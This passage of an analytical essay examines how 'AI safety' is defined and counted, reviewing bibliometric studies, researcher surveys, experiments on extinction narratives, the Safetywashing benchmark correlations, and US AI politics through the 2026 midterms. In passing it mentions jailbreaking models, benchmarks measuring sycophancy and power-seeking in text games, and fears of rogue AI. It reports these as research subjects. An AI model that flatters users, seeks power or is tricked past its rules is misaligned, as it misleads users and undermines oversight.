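The mixed authors may also work across the two fields less than their label suggests. The study's preprint lists "testing" and "validation" as safety keywords, so someone who works only on bias could be classed as mixed for describing how they validated a result. When Roytburg and Miller tried their keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the safety list wrongly picked up 41.3% of the papers it should have ignored, and the ethics list 56%. They added the language model for this reason, but it only decided whether a paper stayed in the study, and the keywords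 still decided its camp.

The keyword lists also predetermine much of the answer. Job automation, deepfakes and content moderation are ethics keywords, while misuse and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) are safety keywords. A paper that treated job losses purely as a safety problem would count as mixed at most.

Roytburg and Miller's other evidence of separation is weaker. They measured what share of researcher pairs were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. The share was 16.9% for pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. But it was only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

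They also call the connection between the camps fragile, because 58.0% of the shortest routes between them pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. That figure fell to 38.3% when they rearranged the links at random, so the network does depend unusually heavily on a few prolific people. But it was still 52.9% when they kept the links and shuffled only the authors' camp labels. The same few people would therefore connect almost any two groups of these authors, so the result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

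Roytburg and Miller are right that few papers combine the two subjects, but their evidence that researchers from the two groups rarely work together is much less convincing. They also pool six years of co-authorship data, so they cannot tell whether the groups have collaborated more or less since 2020.

Silva matched 4,317 papers that appear in both studies and compared their labels. Silva's model gave the same label to 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but to only 27.3% of the 1,882 they had called safety. It put most of the rest of those 1,882 under reliability or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller had followed a broad definition of safety that includes robustness and uncertainty.

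Researchers therefore seem to agree fairly well on what AI ethics is, but not on which technical work counts as safety. Under the broader definition, AI safety was already a wide field in 2020, and part of the growth Silva records is existing reliability research being extended to language models.

### Who works in the field

Headcounts also depend on the definition, and the field could have about a thousand members or well over ten thousand. One estimate from 2025 put it at about 1,100 full-time workers, which cannot include most of the 9,634 people in Roytburg and Miller's data who had written only on safety. About 87% of those people had published a single paper on the subject at these conferences, so many of them may have been students or visitors from other parts of machine learning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition would also add fairness researchers, and the same conferences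 had 7,264 people who wrote only on ethics.

The smaller figure better matches the community that Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have studied. They describe how it recruits people and spreads ideas through web forums, career advice and prize competitions. Silva's summary of their work describes a lively but insular group that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and overlapping funding sources. Someone who enters the field this way may learn a lot about loss of control before meeting anyone who studies discrimination. But a machine-learning student who writes one paper on jailbreaking may have used none of these channels. The growth in conference papers has probably made the people who use the label more varied than that community.

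For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The 93 included 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI together with its social setting, 25 who work on governance and 10 who work on ethical theory. Of these, 77 said they belonged to more than one research area. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together. People who want nothing to do with the other field would be unlikely to attend, so the proportion who belong to more than one area is probably lower elsewhere.

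Even in this friendly sample, the technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others. Because these were the technical researchers most likely to cooperate, the result is more persuasive than a similar one from a random sample. One governance researcher complained that the conference still favoured safety over ethics because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another interviewee thought the two groups used different methods but reasoned in much the same way.

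Bo and colleagues asked people from different disciplines to rate four risks, including human extinction, biased decisions and the loss of skills through reliance on AI. The disciplines broadly agreed on how serious each risk was, and the group as a whole rated extinction and biased decisions among the higher ones. This is some evidence against the idea that the fields stay separate because each dismisses the other's fears, though people who do dismiss them may not have taken part.

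The technical researchers differed more from the social researchers in how they wanted to study the risks, and saw less advantage in studying people directly. Silva similarly found that 93.8% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and only about 1% included a study of people. Research on discrimination at work or on a teenager's attachment to a chatbot often requires interviews or experiments with people, so it will be hard for a field that rarely uses these methods to cover such subjects.

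Cost is part of the reason. One person told Bo and colleagues that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a human-AI interaction study that would have cost about $300,000. But the social researchers reported similar shortages of time and money, yet carried out such studies more often. They were also less likely to say that they had been held back by not being sure of the methods. Training and preference therefore probably explain more of the difference than money does. Some interviewees also described advisers who opposed research with human subjects or saw little value in it.

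## Does a single label help or harm the work done under it?

People who argue about what "AI safety" should mean usually assume that the name affects the work. Some critics think warnings of extinction distract from harms AI already causes. Others think a vague label lets companies pass off ordinary progress as safety. Campaigners disagree about whether a broad label wins them allies or makes them enemies.

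### Whether talk of extinction distracts

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and asked for discussion of "actual risks" instead, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes their view. If talk of extinction distracts people from biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs, reading about it should make them less worried about those problems.

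*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style constant. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter.

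The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, they made AI seem more capable of causing those too, by 0.18 points. In the third, the rise was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Participants in that study thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

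One result does suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The third study found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Judging by its published p-value, its result is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points but not with one of 0.4. Half of the people in the second study were British and nobody in the third was, so the results may differ because British readers reacted differently.

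A LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes from the study that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes is more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her wording fits the experiment better, because participants could give every danger a ten, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, also treats the study as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

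Public opinion is a poor guide to budgets. Participants in 2024 were more worried about present harms, yet in February 2025 the British government dropped bias from its institute's priorities, citing security rather than extinction.

Some recent complaints are about who gets heard. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists covered Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic at length in September 2026 but hardly questioned where his claims came from. It argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, while its critics go unheard or end up in the "sceptics box". Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a speech in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned researchers that they were neglecting immediate dangers such as addiction to chatbots. When an audience member replied that these were already well known, she said she kept hearing people discuss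 "mass unemployment versus human extinction". Tufekci therefore treats job losses as part of the distraction, whereas Hoes and Gilardi count them among the present harms.

Lawmakers have acted on the danger Tufekci mentioned. New York and California both regulated companion chatbots before her complaint could have influenced them much. There is also no clear sign that safety research has displaced ethics research. In Silva's counts, ethics papers roughly kept their share of the leading conferences while safety research grew, though that share might have risen without the competition.

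Warnings about extinction could also help people with more immediate complaints. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians were using the warnings from Anthropic's researchers to call for hearings and pauses, and suggests this could well lead to pauses in building data centres. People living near a proposed data centre, who mostly worry about noise, water and electricity bills, would benefit from such a pause even if they didn't fear a rogue AI.

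News archives and budgets could settle more of this than another opinion survey. Coxon resigned on 8 September, so researchers could count the stories that the same newspapers ran on discrimination, surveillance and chatbots in the months before and after. They could also compare research funders that took up extinction risk with similar funders that did not, and see which cut their grants for work on present harms.

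### Whether ordinary progress passes as safety

Larger AI models usually do better on many kinds of test. If researchers have labelled some of those tests "safety", a company can train a larger model and report progress on safety without having worked on it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how many safety tests would allow this. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies and campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI.

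They collected the results of 26 chat models, along with 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. They first gave each model a single score for general ability, based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Write B for a table with one row for each model and one column for each test, and rescale every column so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds PC₁, the set of weights on the 12 tests that brings out the largest differences between models. The score of model i is

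capabilityᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ,

which is a weighted sum of its test results. Among the chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in all 12 tests.

Next, they ranked the models by general ability and by each safety benchmark, then compared each safety ranking with the ability ranking using Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

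TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from a model. Scores on it correlated at 81.2% with general ability. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams meant to test much the same thing. A company that raised its TruthfulQA score might therefore only have made its model more capable in general.

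Scores on a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers, had a correlation of −66.8% with model capability. The more capable chat models of the time tended to be more sycophantic, so a company could not expect to improve its score just by building a larger model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
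| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer, used as a test of alignment | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
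| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |

A property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is less likely to mislead a patient, whatever the reason for the improvement. But when the correlation is high, we can infer little from a good score about whether the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable.

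The high correlations may have another explanation. The richest companies may train the most capable models and also spend the most on safety, so both scores would rise together even if ability did nothing for safety. Base models provide a partial check because they have not yet had the later training that usually includes most of the safety work. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% among these models. Spending on safety could therefore explain some of the pattern, but probably not most of it.

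A test can also be sound for one purpose and misleading for another. The Brier score, which penalises confident wrong answers, can help a researcher compare two ways of making one model's confidence more realistic. But when Ren and colleagues used it to compare different language models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it mostly measured how often each model was right.

In the table, the benchmarks for scalable oversight and alignment, two of the field's oldest subjects, are among those that track ability most closely. The three tests of bias, a subject that came under the "safety" label later, track it much less closely. The table therefore does not support the idea that AI safety became easy to fake because the label widened, and going back to a narrower meaning would not solve the problem.

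Other tests of bias do track ability. BBQ also has a set of questions that supply the missing facts, so a model only needs to read carefully to answer them. Scores on this set had a 76.8% correlation with ability, and the BBQ paper had presented it as a check on comprehension. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless cited its models' improvement on these questions as progress in safety. This may have been a mistake, but it is still a case of what they call safetywashing, because they use the word for unintentional cases too.

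Ren and colleagues want to define AI safety as a set of research goals that are measurably separate from general progress in ability. Anyone with the test results could check whether a project qualifies, which is not true of definitions based on a researcher's aims. But the field's boundaries would then depend on which models existed. If larger models began to flatter people less, research on flattery might stop counting as safety, and it would have to count again if the next generation flattered people more. The definition would also exclude some work that Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include, such as research that both reduces harm and makes models more capable.

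The correlations are more than two years old, and the sample included models that companies have since replaced, such as Llama-3 70B, so the figures for TruthfulQA and sycophancy may no longer hold. The method is easy to repeat, however, and someone could apply it to the system cards that companies publish today. This would mean predicting each safety score from the model's general ability and counting only the improvement beyond that prediction. If little improvement remained across the industry, the complaint about safetywashing would be justified.

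### Whether a wide label wins allies

On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. They disagree about nearly everything, but both talked about AI going rogue (Brumfiel, 2026, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*). According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the camps produced by NPR, Sanders called for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and no Chinese access to American AI. They could cooperate on regulating American companies, but Bannon's plan to cut China off would make Sanders's treaty much harder to negotiate.

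Other concerns about AI also cross party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). That November, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said that Trump needed to listen to religious Americans, workers and campaigners for child safety, according to Weigel's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025). In a Quinnipiac University poll published around the start of October 2026, about seven in ten voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter AI guardrails. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) also reports that 55% of Republicans, 76% of independents and 85% of Democrats opposed having an AI data centre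 in their community.

The name "AI safety" has contributed little to this broad alliance, and journalists still often use it narrowly. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the fear that superintelligent AI might cause human extinction as "a cause sometimes dubbed AI safety". NPR's guide calls the whole dispute the AI safety debate, but puts "safetyists", who fear catastrophe, in a different camp from both AI ethics and the populist right. People who want AI restricted because of jobs, children or electricity bills don't seem to need a label in common with those who fear extinction.

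### What the midterms showed

Democrats and candidates who wanted AI regulated did well in the elections of 3 November. Tomorrow Together, a group that supports such candidates, won all six races in which it spent money. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But higher percentages said the same of corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Some people in the industry saw the results as a verdict on Trump.

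Voters in ten states also decided local or state questions about data centres. In 44 of the 45 cases with complete counts, they approved new restrictions or rejected new projects. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that the measures ranged from bans to rules about planning permission. Both accounts can be true, but the total makes the opposition look more evenly spread across the country than it was.

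The Center for AI Safety warns in its newsletter that it is hard to tell how much unemployment, harm to children or loss of control affected people's votes, because campaigns against data centres have mostly been about pollution, noise and bills. Someone bothered by a data centre's noise and someone afraid of extinction could both have told the pollster that AI was a major factor. The warning is more convincing from the Center than it would be from an opponent, because the Center would like voters to care about catastrophic risk.

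The two groups might still help each other. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that more than 800 local groups in 49 states oppose data centre projects, and that the number of groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. But the Center for AI Safety doubts that local bans would prevent a catastrophe. Companies can build in another state or abroad, and better algorithms can make models more capable without new buildings. So an alliance over data centres could succeed without solving the alignment community's main problem.

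### What allies want in return

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put several concerns into one bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would ban new data centres until Congress had passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls the bill poorly thought out and says AI populism has not worked out as people in traditional AI safety might have hoped. Under the bill, someone who wanted only the safety provisions would also have to wait for Congress to agree on electricity prices and how to share the economic gains.

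In *the flood*, a piece on the politics of AI, Anton Leicht argues that a wide coalition is good at blocking laws but bad at making deals. Technology companies want federal law to override the states' AI rules, and safety advocates might accept this in exchange for federal rules on the most dangerous systems. Leicht thinks most of the advocates' allies, including unions and child-safety groups, would never agree, because they would lose state laws they care about and get little in return. A narrower deal may be possible. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, told Broadband Breakfast that Congress would not override state AI laws broadly but might do so for safety testing alone.

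Safety advocates may not have the power to make this trade anyway. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that House Democrats were likely to oppose a federal AI bill, GAAIA, because they didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too, and neither party's reasons had much to do with the meaning of "safety".

### Who the opponents attack

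After Coxon's resignation, Trump's officials began to criticise effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has funded much of the research on extinction risk. NPR's guide quotes a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump has dismissed fears of rogue AI as a hoax and described attempts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy, according to Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration*. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* reports that investors who want faster development call their opponents a well-financed doomsday "cult" and accuse them of helping large companies use regulation to crush smaller rivals.

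These attacks mainly target people who fear extinction. Leicht suggests a reason in another piece, *the devil you know*. No Republican politician is an effective altruist, so Trump's advisers can attack the movement without political consequences within their party. If they were as dismissive of people who worry about jobs or mental health, powerful Republican lawmakers would turn on them. On this account, safety advocates who talk only about extinction are an easy target, and talking about jobs and children as well gives them some protection.

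That protection depends on which subjects they add. Adding discrimination had the opposite effect in 2025, when conservatives used it to dismiss the field as "woke AI". Job losses and harm to children worry people in both parties, but adding them can look opportunistic. *how anti ai propaganda hurts the public*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns of a flood of one-sided messages on these subjects and notes that they motivate people to act. It takes the harms seriously but objects to organisations that exaggerate them for their own benefit.

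Campaign spending shows signs of a partisan split that is less clear among voters. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*, citing a Newsweek analysis, reports that groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republican candidates and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats. If this continues, Republican voters who dislike data centres may come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, regardless of the label its supporters use.

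The race that attracted the most attention is weak evidence about the label's effect. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on advanced AI, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future, an industry-funded campaign group, made him its main target. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act and supported a moratorium on data centres. Voters therefore could not reject AI safety by choosing him over Bores.

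Experts who disagree about the main danger of AI can still want similar things. For an article in November 2026, WIRED consulted specialists from several fields, and Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises their answers in Romanian. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute worried about unreliable models in nuclear operations and said that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence. Steph Guerra of the RAND Corporation worried about engineered diseases, Sayash Kapoor about cyberattacks, Natalie Foster about workers' protections, and John DeNero about students who no longer solve problems themselves. Yoshua Bengio warned of a race for dominance between countries and between companies, and wanted the most advanced AI development to slow down. Most thought that safeguards were not keeping up with the technology, so they could jointly demand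 stronger ones, though Khlaaf and Guerra would need very different safeguards.

Researchers could test whether the name itself helps. They could show the same bill to randomly chosen Republicans, Democrats and independents, describing it to different groups as a law on AI safety, AI security, child protection or human extinction. Other participants could see the bill without its sections on jobs or discrimination. This would separate the effect of the label from the effect of what the bill does. For instance, Republicans might support a law on workers' rights and AI but turn against it when it is called an "AI safety" bill.
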